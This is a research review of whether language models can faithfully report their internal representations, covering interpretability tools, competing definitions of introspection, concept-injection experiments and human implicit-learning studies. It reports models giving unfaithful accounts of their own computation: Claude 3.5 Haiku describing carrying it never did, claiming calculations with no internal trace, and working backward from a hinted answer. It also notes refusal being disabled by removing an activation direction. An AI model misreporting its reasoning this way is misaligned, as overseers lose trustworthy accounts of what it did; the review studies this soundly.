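# Which Internal Representations a Language Model Can Faithfully Report

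## Internal features and the explanations a language model gives

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. To produce each word, it computes long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers carry information, such as which language a passage is in, whether a subject is plural, or what digit a sum ends in. Researchers call these patterns internal representations. The model can also write explanations of how it reached an answer. These explanations mention few of the representations behind the answer, and some describe a process that never took place. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, offers ways to check an explanation against the computation.

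In a well-known example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. Their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describes parallel paths. One estimated the sum's rough size. In it, a component for "add something near 57" fed another for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which fed a third for "the sum is near 92". A separate path worked out only the last digit. The model had in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, and the entry for 6 plus 9 pointed to a sum ending in 5. Combining "near 92" with "ending in 5" gives 95.

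The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. When they traced the 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same components as before. The reply is partly right because the model did look up 6 plus 9. But in the traced circuit, the tens digit came from the rough estimate, and no component corresponded to carrying.

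Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers an explanation for the mismatch. The model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations people have written, but it has to learn to do sums internally without such a guide, so it develops its own methods.

Lindsey and colleagues trace circuits in a more readable substitute for the model, and they say the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. They therefore check their circuits by intervening on the original model. For instance, the "6 plus 9" component is also active when Haiku completes a journal citation whose volume number and founding date imply the year 1995. Replacing it with the "9 plus 9" component changed the predicted year to 1998, which is good evidence that the model uses the lookup. It is harder to establish that the model doesn't carry the one, because a method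 that captures only part of a computation can miss steps.

### How a transformer holds information

Claude and most other current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its own position. At every position it maintains a vector called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a report by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes this vector as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately. At the first layer, the residual stream encodes little more than which token is at that position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token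 in the vocabulary. The model uses these scores to choose the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Attention lets a transformer use information from earlier positions, so a model asked how it did a sum can in principle draw on what it computed while doing it. This doesn't guarantee that its answer will be true.

A feature is a representation treated as a direction in this space of vectors. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature's activation as the inner product ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, where *h* is the residual stream at some layer and position and *v* is the feature's direction. The more closely *h* lines up with *v*, the larger the activation. If the activation is large on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a reasonable label is "city names".

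A model with a few thousand dimensions per layer seems to represent millions of concepts, but a space has room for only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap a little. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of superposition that requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover the value of each feature to within a stated tolerance.

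Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives a small example in which five features lie in a plane, with their directions forming a regular pentagon, so that neighbours are 72° apart. If two neighbours are active at strength 1 and their vectors are added, reading the sum along the first direction gives about 1.31 instead of 1, because the second feature contributes cos 72°, or about 0.31. This excess, called interference, stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once. Higher-dimensional spaces have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

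Overlapping features are easier to mistake for one another when they are also close in meaning. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) contrasts two kinds of overlap. Marine biology and abstract algebra can share dimensions with little interference because they almost never come up together. The days of the week, which are close in meaning, may share a region of the model's representation space because it must represent their order and cycle.

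### Reading a feature

Transformers can learn to compute a carry. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) examines small models trained on arithmetic and finds that they carry correctly even across long runs of digit pairs that sum to nine, as in 555555555 + 444444448. To test whether a general language model represents a carry internally, researchers usually start with a linear probe.

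A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict a property the researcher chose in advance. In Levine's example, the researcher stops the computation at the end of "The keys on the table ..." and looks for a weighted sum of the activations that exceeds a threshold when the subject is plural. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained such probes on Olmo-3-7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, and recovered the carries at each column of a sum.

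In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B represents carries in a more graded way when it adds three ten-digit numbers. In the shorter sum 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11, so together they contribute 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51 to the hundreds column. The method taught in school carries only the whole-number part, 1, but Qwen's activations vary smoothly with the full quantity. Wen and colleagues attribute the model's errors to noise that pushes this quantity over a whole-number boundary. Their probes could often read the correct digit from the same vector that led the model to write a wrong one.

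A probe's success shows that information is present but not that the model uses it, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out. A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because a linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear one would recover. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which two features share a single dimension, one pushing the value up and the other down. If each is active one time in a hundred, a simple nonlinear decoder explains about 99% of the variance in each feature, while the best linear decoder explains only half.

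Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require researchers to choose a target. They train this separate network to rebuild activation vectors from a large dictionary of directions, under a penalty that keeps all but a few directions at zero for any given input. People or other models then label each direction by looking at the texts on which it is active. The components in the addition study came from a relative of the SAE, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, which stands in for the model's MLP neurons. With all such tools, the dictionary may be a convenient description of the activations that doesn't match the divisions the model itself uses. On this point, Shi and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

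The logit lens, which *CBMAS* (2026) dates to 2020, needs no training. It applies the unembedding to the residual stream at a middle layer, as if it were the last layer, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. This assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, which is only approximately true, and in early layers the lists tend to be uninterpretable. A later method, the Jacobian lens, is meant to correct this.

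### Changing a feature

Researchers test whether a representation matters by changing it and observing the effect on the model's output. Steering adds a vector to the activations. For example, adding the right vector after "The keys on the table ..." makes "are" more likely relative to "is". Levine also describes work by Arditi and colleagues, who turned refusal on or off in several public chat models by adding or subtracting a single direction. Ablation removes a feature. Anthropic's researchers found that before Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, it had already activated a representation of "rabbit" as that line's last word. When they removed this representation, the line ended in "habit", and when they inserted "green" instead, it ended in "green".

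Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Li and colleagues describe running a model on "Paris is the capital of", replacing one activation with its counterpart from "Rome is the capital of", and measuring how much the output changes. In a related experiment, Lindsey and colleagues gave a model the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", suppressed the features for Texas, and activated those for California, taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", so an unwritten intermediate step, identifying the state, had determined its answer.

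The carry does much worse on this kind of test. Dalton built 64 pairs of sums that differed in one incoming carry, chosen so that a successful swap would change exactly one digit of the answer. Patching activations directly never produced the expected answer. A method that learns which part of the activation to exchange did so in 1 of the 64 pairs early in the model's post-training and in 8 at the end. Steering along the probes' directions also failed. The carry may be spread over many places, or these interventions may have missed the right one. Dalton says the results don't show which.

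A probe might well find carry information in Haiku too, but that alone would not make Haiku's reply accurate. The reply is about how the model got 95, so it is accurate only if the carry helped produce that answer.

### Explanations before and after the answer

A language model can write an explanation before or after its answer, and the timing affects what could make the explanation true. A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. The model processes this text as it produces the answer, so the answer can depend on it. An explanation requested afterward, like Haiku's account of its addition, can't have influenced the answer. It can be right because the model draws on what it computed earlier, or because a standard explanation happens to fit.

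The same words can therefore be a step in the model's computation in one place and a false account of it in another. Dalton had Olmo-3 write out its additions, then blocked the model's attention to one stretch of the text at a time and measured how much its later predictions shifted. By the end of post-training, blocking statements about carries, such as "Carry the 1", shifted the predictions more than blocking randomly chosen stretches, even though every attempt to control the model's internal carry signal had failed.

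Reasoning text isn't reliable just because it comes before the answer. Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched internal features for the square root of 64. But when asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, and the researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint at the answer, it could also work backwards to find steps that led to that answer.

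Li and colleagues distinguish plausible explanations, which a reader would find convincing, from faithful ones, which describe the computation that produced the output. Haiku's account of carrying is highly plausible, and it would be correct for most people who learned addition at school. A faithful report must accurately describe an internal state or process, and that state or process must have caused the report. The causal condition excludes reports that are accurate by luck. If another model did add by carrying, but only repeated the textbook method it had learned, its report would be accurate but would give little evidence of how well it reports its own processes. Researchers can test for the causal link by changing the state and checking whether the report changes with it.

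Plausibility is a poor guide to either condition. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) compares how often fourteen models reported having an answer on the tip of the tongue with a behavioural count of cases of knowing without naming. The behavioural count ranged from 132 to 521 across models, while the number of reports ranged from 4 to 1,468. This suggests that the reports reflect a model family's verbal style more than its internal states. The problem remains when a separate system gives the explanation. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) surveys tools that use an auxiliary model to translate activations into sentences, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a coherent explanation from one such tool may still be inaccurate.

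People have the same trouble. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache compare the addition case to choice blindness, in which people give reasons for a choice they did not make. They note that human introspection is real but mostly limited to slow, step-by-step thinking.

Some reports by language models track their internal processes. *Can LLMs Introspect?*, a 2026 review, describes models that researchers trained to give random weights to the attributes of options. The weights the models reported correlated with the weights behind their choices at about 0.5, and at about 0.75 after training in accurate self-report, though the models may have been recalling a learned fact about themselves. In contrast, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes eight open models that did no better than guessing when reporting an intervention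 on their own activations. Linear probes detected the same intervention with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A model fine-tuned for the task reported the intervention almost perfectly.

So a model can hold information that it doesn't report, and training can enable it to report that information. We still need to explain why a model can report some representations and not others. This may depend partly on how strong a representation is, how easily the model could confuse it with similar ones, and how long it lasts. It may also depend partly on the processing between the representation and the output, which in Haiku's case led the model to describe a schoolbook method for a sum it had done another way.

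## When a report counts as faithful

Researchers disagree about how a faithful report must be causally linked to the representation it describes, and about whether it must also contain information that an outsider couldn't work out. Much of this dispute is over the word "introspection", which papers define so differently that the same result can meet one paper's definition but not another's.

### Three definitions of introspection

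Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a minimal condition under which a model's statement about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the statement. They apply this condition to replies from Google's Gemini models. In one reply, Gemini described how it had written a poem about elephants and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. This reply fails the condition because Gemini can't read aloud and was most plausibly imitating the way people describe their writing.

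Comșa and Shanahan accept another reply, about sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Gemini has no direct access to this setting. They asked it to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, and answered "low" because the sentence was simple and factual. At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love, and answered "high". The model inferred the temperature from a sentence that the temperature had shaped.

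Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this condition is too easy to meet. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but this isn't introspection, because anyone could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, which means the model must learn about its internal state by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They require this because a self-report adds nothing if an outsider can learn just as much from the same text.

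They also tested the temperature case by asking four GPT and Gemini models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at 21 temperature settings. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than they judged other models' temperatures. Comșa and Shanahan offered their examples to illustrate a concept and did not measure accuracy, so these results count against their main example but not against their definition.

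Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the description is true.
- **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because it learned to in training is accurate but ungrounded.
- **Internality:** the causal path runs inside the model and doesn't pass through text it has already written. A model that notices its own strange replies and infers that someone has jailbroken it fails here.
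- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers the fact about its own state before or while reporting it. Suppose researchers stimulate the model so that it tends to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and end with "love" only because that word is now the likeliest.

Lindsey doesn't directly demonstrate the last of these, but looks for indirect evidence by asking the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. A tendency to say "love" doesn't by itself make the model answer "yes" to that question.

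These definitions can be compared on three kinds of true report.

| True report | Comșa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | Lindsey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct guess | Fails | Fails | Fails grounding |
| An inference from the model's own earlier words | Passes | Fails | Fails internality |
| A report caused by a different internal signal that happens to agree | Fails | Can pass | Fails grounding |

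In the last row's example, one of Song and colleagues' models wrote a crazy sentence at a high temperature and correctly answered "high", but probably because the prompt contained the word "crazy". All three definitions exclude that case. A wrong cause inside the model is harder to deal with. Suppose two internal signals rise and fall together, and the model describes one while its answer depends on the other. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Tang and colleagues in which accurate self-reports relied on correlated information in this way. Privileged access doesn't exclude such a report, since the signal it depends on may be reliable, easy to compute and unavailable to outsiders. Researchers could detect the mistake only by changing one signal without the other. A study therefore needs two controls, one for what an outsider could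 infer and one for which state caused the report.

### Who counts as an outsider

Whether a model has privileged access depends on what an outside observer is allowed to do. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who sees only the model's input and output. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if this observer can't reliably recover it but the model can, because its internal states encode it. Song and colleagues also let the observer run experiments on the model, provided they take no more computation than the model's own process.

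The difference matters for the models that learned random weights for the attributes of options and then reported those weights. Someone reading a single conversation couldn't have known the weights, but they could have estimated them by asking the model to make many choices, which is how the researchers measured them.

Other studies use a second model as the outsider. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on records of that behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that the two models may differ in their training data or in how they learn, which could produce the same gap without introspection. The first model could also gain an advantage by working out internally what it would answer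 and then describing that answer. It would then be doing its usual task without examining how it produces answers.

A report can be faithful without privileged access. If a model could reliably infer its sampling temperature from its own writing, its reports of the temperature would be accurate and the temperature would have caused them. But they wouldn't show that the model can draw on an internal representation directly, because the model would have gotten the information from text that anyone could read. Experiments on which representations a model can report have to rule out this kind of inference.

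### Results that the prompt could explain

*Can LLMs Introspect?*, by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, argues that two well-known kinds of experiment don't establish introspection in a strong sense. In the first, researchers ask a model to predict labels computed from its own activations, and in the second, they ask it to detect tampering with those activations.

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave a model sentences describing moral and immoral acts, measured its activations along a chosen direction, and converted each measurement to a label of 0 or 1. They then showed the model a series of sentences with their labels and asked it to label a new one. Models did best when the direction separated moral from immoral acts. They also did fairly well on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and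 better on those that accounted for more of the variation. The researchers concluded that a model can report only a small part of its internal activity, and that meaning and variance help determine which part.

But the sentences themselves may reveal the labels. One sentence in the dataset describes telling a crying baby "I loved her", and another replaces "loved" with "hated". A model can label these by judging the acts, without monitoring its activations. Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the moral labels before fitting the direction. This still gave a real direction in the model's activation space, but it no longer matched morality. Accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always giving the more common label. For the principal components, they trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings, the vectors for each token before any layer has processed them. These classifiers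 matched or beat the model's own predictions.

They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting beliefs. A prompt might state that George Auriol worked in London when the model had learned that he worked in Paris. Steinmetz Yalon's team measured how easily they could decode each city from the model's activations, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. On one version of the task, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time. A classifier that saw only the embeddings of two names from the prompt was right 57% of the time. The classifier had 450 training examples before balancing and the model had 30, so the scores aren't a fair comparison of skill, but they do show that the names alone carry enough information to do as well as the model did.

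Li, Xiong and colleagues could reply that a model need not use a shortcut just because one exists. Singh and colleagues accept this. They show that the results don't require privileged access, but they don't claim that no version of the task could. Li, Xiong and colleagues could also explain the failure on shuffled labels. If models can report only a few directions, as they hold, we should expect a model to fail on an arbitrary one. But to make their case, they would need a direction that the model can report and the input doesn't reveal.

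Aoki and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut from a related task, in which models control their activations. They had each model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score, without telling it that the score came from a probe for a property such as positive sentiment. The words never changed, so the model could raise the score only by changing its internal state. Across four models and three datasets, some effects were statistically significant but small and inconsistent. On the sentiment task, the probe's reading rose even when the scores were random. These results weaken earlier claims that models can control their activations, but they are less informative about reporting, since a model might be able to read a state it can't change. The probes were also only about 73% accurate, which made the feedback noisy.

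### Detecting an intervention

The tampering experiments use concept injection, in which researchers add a concept's vector to a model's activations and ask what the model notices. Success requires privileged access because the prompt gives no clue to whether an injection took place. Singh and colleagues object that success in Lindsey's version doesn't show that a model detected the change to its activations, since it could have succeeded by detecting anything odd. Every trial was either normal or injected, so "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials.

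To separate the two, they added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original kinds of trial, often reported an injection on the new ones. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 48.5% of the new trials but on only 10.9% of those with a real injection.

They then offered "prompt manipulation" as a third possible answer. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B answered "injection" on 40% of the injected trials and "prompt manipulation" on 38%. It was somewhat sensitive to the difference, answering "injection" on only 17% of the trials where the prompt alone had been manipulated. But it was far from reliable, and its answers varied widely between concepts.

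Lindsey has a better reply than Li, Xiong and colleagues do. A prompt about an obsession presumably changes the model's internal state too, so a model that reports an unusual thought may be right about the thought but wrong about its source. Singh and colleagues themselves say that a system could monitor the content of its states without knowing their source. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) gives this reply some support. The model it tested could often identify which of nine concepts had been injected earlier in a conversation, which would take more than a general sense that something was odd. The model also detected injections about as well when the prompt wrongly described them as changes to its weights.

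So these experiments may support a claim about content ("the model is representing death") but not one about source ("someone injected this"). Lindsey's definition requires only that the model describe some aspect of its state.

### Whether a report needs a representation of a representation

Singh and colleagues also require second-order computation, which resembles Lindsey's fourth criterion. The report must come from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". Their example of a failure is a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeds a certain length. The rule could be highly accurate, and the alteration would cause the report, but nothing in the system would represent its activations as activations.

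Rubin and colleagues gave OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences, added a vector to its activations on one of them, and asked the model which sentence they had altered. Early in training, a linear probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of base training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. Probes also located the change more often than chance in networks with random weights. A correct answer may therefore depend on a signal that almost any transformer would carry, so it is weak evidence that the model can report anything else about its computation.

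Researchers disagree about what evidence from inside the model would settle whether a report is faithful. Singh and colleagues look for a monitoring process that can be separated from the task. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) looks for computational structure shared by a decision and the report about it, which is nearly the opposite. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies Lindsey's four criteria to reports of where an injection took place. It identifies components that influence whether the model reports an injection and which position it names, and presents this as support for a "functional metacognitive interpretation".

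Shared structure is the more relevant evidence for faithfulness because it helps show whether the same state drives both the decision and the report. The second-order condition is stricter than faithfulness requires. The rule that responds to long vectors gives a faithful report of one narrow fact if the alteration causes the change in length.

### Reports that change with the wording

One way to test faithfulness is to change an internal state and check whether the report changes accordingly. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, instead keeps the situation the same, changes only the language around it, and checks whether the report stays unchanged.

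Szeider gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 the impossible task of submitting data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new demand. With each action, the model had to rate how unpleasant its current state was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In one condition, it could also use a tool described as clearing "processing strain" and returning its internal state to baseline. The tool only produced a message that the reset was complete. In a control condition, the model had a neutrally described tool for checking the system's status.

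After using the reset tool, models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, even though no run succeeded. The drop ranged from 0.38 points for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were already low, to 1.52 for Gemini. After the neutral tool, the drop ranged from zero for Claude to 0.57 for Grok. The comparison with the neutral tool matters because the models chose when to use the tools. If they used them when their ratings were at a peak, the ratings would have fallen somewhat anyway.

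The tool's description alone produced the effect, without the reassuring message. When Szeider also told the models to ignore such language and rate only their progress on the task, Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell. Claude stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a comparison.

The ratings may still have been faithful, because the experiment held only the task fixed. The description could have changed the models' activations, which the experiment didn't measure. Szeider compares this possibility to a placebo. A patient who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain may be accurately describing a real change. If something similar happened here, the ratings were faithful to an internal state that a few words could shift. Whether or not they were faithful, the ratings are a poor guide to how the task is going. To test their faithfulness, researchers would need to find an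 internal state that the ratings are supposed to describe, and check whether it changes with the description and causes changes in the rating.

### Reporting a content and explaining a process

Some reports name something a model is representing, and others say what that representation did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by Šekrst and Geld, connects this difference to research on human verbal reports. In 1980, the psychologists Ericsson and Simon distinguished between reporting information one is attending to during a task and explaining why one reached a decision, which requires further inference. People may do the first well and the second badly. This helps reconcile Ericsson and Simon's view with that of Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often explain their judgments using general beliefs about how such judgments come about.

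The two kinds of report also affect people differently. Šekrst and Geld cite a 2011 analysis by Fox and colleagues of 94 studies, which found that simply thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy, while having to describe or explain one's thinking was associated with changes in performance.

A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. The first turns an activation into a short English description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld consider a description in which a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough for the second part to rebuild the activation, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering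 the reward.

The method's developers checked some of this by deleting individual claims from the descriptions. Removing true claims worsened reconstruction more than removing false ones, though the pattern was noisy. But they deleted only claims about the input text, so the check doesn't cover claims about what a state does.

What an internal state represents can be uncertain even when we know which inputs activate it. A state that is active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso might represent Texas, or large cities in the southern United States. By replacing the Texas features with California ones, Anthropic showed that the features represented something like Texas and that the model used them to find the capital.

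Ericsson and Simon's framework doesn't transfer directly to these tools, because the autoencoder describes a stored activation after the fact and doesn't attend to anything during a task. Their distinction between naming a content and explaining a process still applies to a model's own reports. When Haiku said it "carried the 1," it named a content, the carry, and explained how it got the tens digit, so the two parts need separate tests.

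## Strength, stability and distinctiveness in research on human learning

The idea that strength, stability and distinctiveness help determine what someone can report comes from research on implicit learning. In this kind of learning, people pick up a pattern without meaning to and often can't describe it afterward. In a common experiment, the serial reaction time task, a mark appears at one of several places on a screen, and the participant presses the matching key as fast as possible. The experimenters don't mention that the places follow a repeating sequence. Participants get faster with practice and slow down sharply when the sequence changes, so they must have learned something about it, but many can't describe it.

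Cleeremans and Jiménez (2001), in *Implicit learning and consciousness*, tried to explain this gap by proposing that the same processes produce both conscious and unconscious learning. In their account, what people can report depends on the quality of the representations that learning has produced so far.

### Quality of representation

Cleeremans and Jiménez count only temporary patterns of activation as representations. The connections between processing units store long-term knowledge, but a person can report this knowledge only through the patterns of activation it produces.

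These patterns vary in three ways. Strength is how many processing units take part and how active they are. Stability is how long a pattern can stay active during processing. Distinctiveness is how little a pattern overlaps with the patterns for similar things. Together, these properties make up the quality of a representation.

Even a poor representation affects behaviour, but only in combination with other cues. A weak trace of the sequence may speed up a keypress when the previous marks have just appeared, but not be enough to bring the next position to mind by itself. As quality improves, people can use the representation on its own, hold back its influence, and put it into words. Cleeremans and Jiménez argue that distinctiveness matters here because people cannot control what they cannot tell apart from something else.

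After long practice, a representation can become so strong that its effects are automatic. Cleeremans and Jiménez predict that such representations are less prominent in experience than moderately strong ones, though attention can make them prominent again. For example, people rarely think about how they walk until they stumble.

They also call quality necessary but not sufficient. A person may fail to report a strong representation because they are attending to something else or don't see its relevance to the situation.

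Strength could also explain why two measures of the same knowledge disagree. Cleeremans and Jiménez cite a neural network built by Munakata and colleagues that gradually learned to represent an object hidden behind a screen. Differences in the strength of such representations could account for infants who seem to know about a hidden object when researchers measure where they look, but not when they measure reaching. Similarly, a probe may recover information that a language model represents too weakly to affect its output.

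### Learning with and without a pause

Cleeremans and Jiménez support their account with an experiment by Destrebecqz and Cleeremans, who trained 24 students on a 12-step sequence. For half of them, the next mark appeared 250 milliseconds after each keypress. For the other half, it appeared immediately, which was meant to leave too little time for strong representations to develop. Both groups learned the sequence. When it changed, responses slowed by 100 milliseconds in the group with the pause and by 68 milliseconds in the group without it.

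The students then had to make 96 keypresses that resembled the sequence, followed by another 96 that avoided it. Avoiding a sequence requires some control over what one knows about it. When trying to avoid the sequence, students trained without a pause still produced an average of 37.7 three-step fragments of it, compared with 31.6 from a sequence they hadn't trained on. Students trained with the pause produced 30.4 and 31.8, respectively, and only this group could later tell fragments of their sequence from new ones.

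We'd expect this result if the pause allowed better representations to form, but the groups were small, and Fu, Dienes and Fu (2010) report that two later teams didn't replicate the crucial findings. The pause may also have given students time to look for a pattern deliberately, which could also explain the result.

### A second system that learns about the first

Cleeremans later extended the account into the radical plasticity hypothesis. As Esser, Lustig and Haider (2021) describe it in *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?*, a first system learns to do the task, and a second system takes the first system's states as input and learns to represent them. For example, the second system might learn to distinguish the first system's guesses from answers based on knowledge. Both systems learn gradually, and a person becomes aware of knowing something when the second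 system's representation is good enough.

Pasquali and colleagues simulated this with pairs of neural networks. One network learned a task, such as classifying strings from an artificial grammar, and the other learned to bet on whether the first was right. Early in training, the second network placed high bets on random answers, but later it bet high only on correct ones.

On this version of the account, a strong representation can go unreported because nothing has learned to read it. But Esser and colleagues point out that knowing that one knows an answer is different from knowing the rule behind it. A network that bets well has learned when to be confident, but that alone wouldn't let it describe the grammar.

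### Finding the pattern by searching

Frensch and colleagues offer a different explanation, the unexpected-event hypothesis. They propose that people notice something surprising about their own behaviour, such as pressing a key before the mark has appeared, and look for a reason. If they find the sequence, they form a new representation of it from what they can observe, without drawing on the one that made their fingers faster.

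If they are right, a person can describe the sequence accurately even though the implicit representation didn't cause the description. Such a description wouldn't be a faithful report of that representation.

Several experiments reviewed by Esser and colleagues fit this account. Haider and Frensch found that more people could describe the sequence when the task let them respond too early, but not when they had a simpler explanation for their early responses, such as a lapse of attention. Esser and Haider gave two groups equal numbers of regular and random trials, either in separate short blocks or mixed together. The separate blocks made changes in fluency easier to notice, and people in that group gained more knowledge that they could report.

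In *Data-driven sequence learning or search*, Schwager, Rünger and colleagues (2012) tested practice and surprise in the same experiment. They gave 252 people a task with six possible responses, in which a repeating six-step sequence determined the correct key. Everyone did 300 training trials and then 180 more, which for two groups included some unexpectedly short pauses. People counted as able to describe the final sequence if they could name at least four consecutive steps.

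| First 300 trials | Last 180 trials | Could describe the final sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Sequence | 20.3% |
| Random | Sequence, with some short pauses | 21.6% |
| Sequence | Same sequence | 30.4% |
| Sequence | Same sequence, with some short pauses | 35.7% |
| Sequence | New sequence | 38.6% |

Practice seems to have helped, since people who worked on one sequence throughout were more likely to describe it than people who encountered it only at the end. But the first group also had more time to find the pattern by searching for it.

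The result for the group that switched sequences is harder to explain by strength alone. These people had practised the final sequence no more than those who began with random trials, and their two sequences shared no transitions. But they were almost twice as likely as the random group without short pauses to be able to describe the final sequence. Schwager and colleagues then excluded people who seemed to have discovered a sequence during training. In the first 180 trials with a given sequence, discovery was still more common among people who had switched to it than among those who began the experiment with it.

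Not all the results favour the unexpected-event hypothesis. The short pauses meant to surprise people had no reliable effect, though they may have been too subtle, since people in a pilot study noticed them only about half the time. The experiment may also have been a weak test of the strength account. Among people who couldn't describe the sequence, those who had practised it were not clearly faster than those who had seen random trials, so their implicit representations may never have become very strong. A defender of the strength account could also argue that practice on one sequence might have strengthened a representation of a rule that all the sequences shared, which was to visit all six positions before repeating any.

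### All-or-none access

In the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, access is all-or-none. The brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, without awareness. At any moment, a small amount of information wins a competition and becomes available to all of these processes, including those that produce speech, which is why people can report it.

Dehaene and Naccache describe evidence that the brain's response changes suddenly at the threshold of awareness. A stimulus below the threshold produces a local response that soon fades. When a stimulus crosses the threshold, activity spreads across the brain about 250 milliseconds later and sustains itself, which they call ignition. When a stimulus is exactly at the threshold, the response varies from trial to trial but tends to be either local or brain-wide. Even a strong stimulus needs attention to reach awareness, so people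 concentrating on one task can fail to see a person in a gorilla costume.

In sequence learning, people who become able to describe the pattern often speed up suddenly, as if they had stopped waiting for each mark and begun to follow a plan. This sudden change fits all-or-none access, but it doesn't rule out gradual learning. Esser and colleagues acknowledge that a slow process can produce an abrupt change, and Cleeremans and Jiménez made the same argument earlier about graded representations.

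The studies that vary how surprising the task is while holding practice constant are more informative. Together, they suggest that search contributes to verbal knowledge and that strength alone doesn't explain it. Search and global access could work together, since a surprise may direct attention to the relevant information. Strength could still matter because, as Schwager and colleagues suggest, an unexpected change in performance may trigger a search more effectively when the representation is stronger.

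### What the accounts predict for a transformer

If Cleeremans and Jiménez's account applies to transformers, a model should name a feature more reliably when its activation is large, when its direction overlaps little with those of similar features, and when it lasts across many layers and token positions. A feature too weak to name should still influence the next token in combination with other cues. A feature strong enough to control the output automatically might be harder to report than a somewhat weaker one.

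The later version, with a second system, predicts that training can make a feature reportable without strengthening it, by teaching later layers to read it. This could explain how fine-tuning enabled a model to report interventions that other open models missed but linear probes detected. To confirm this, researchers would have to check that the fine-tuning hadn't also changed the representation.

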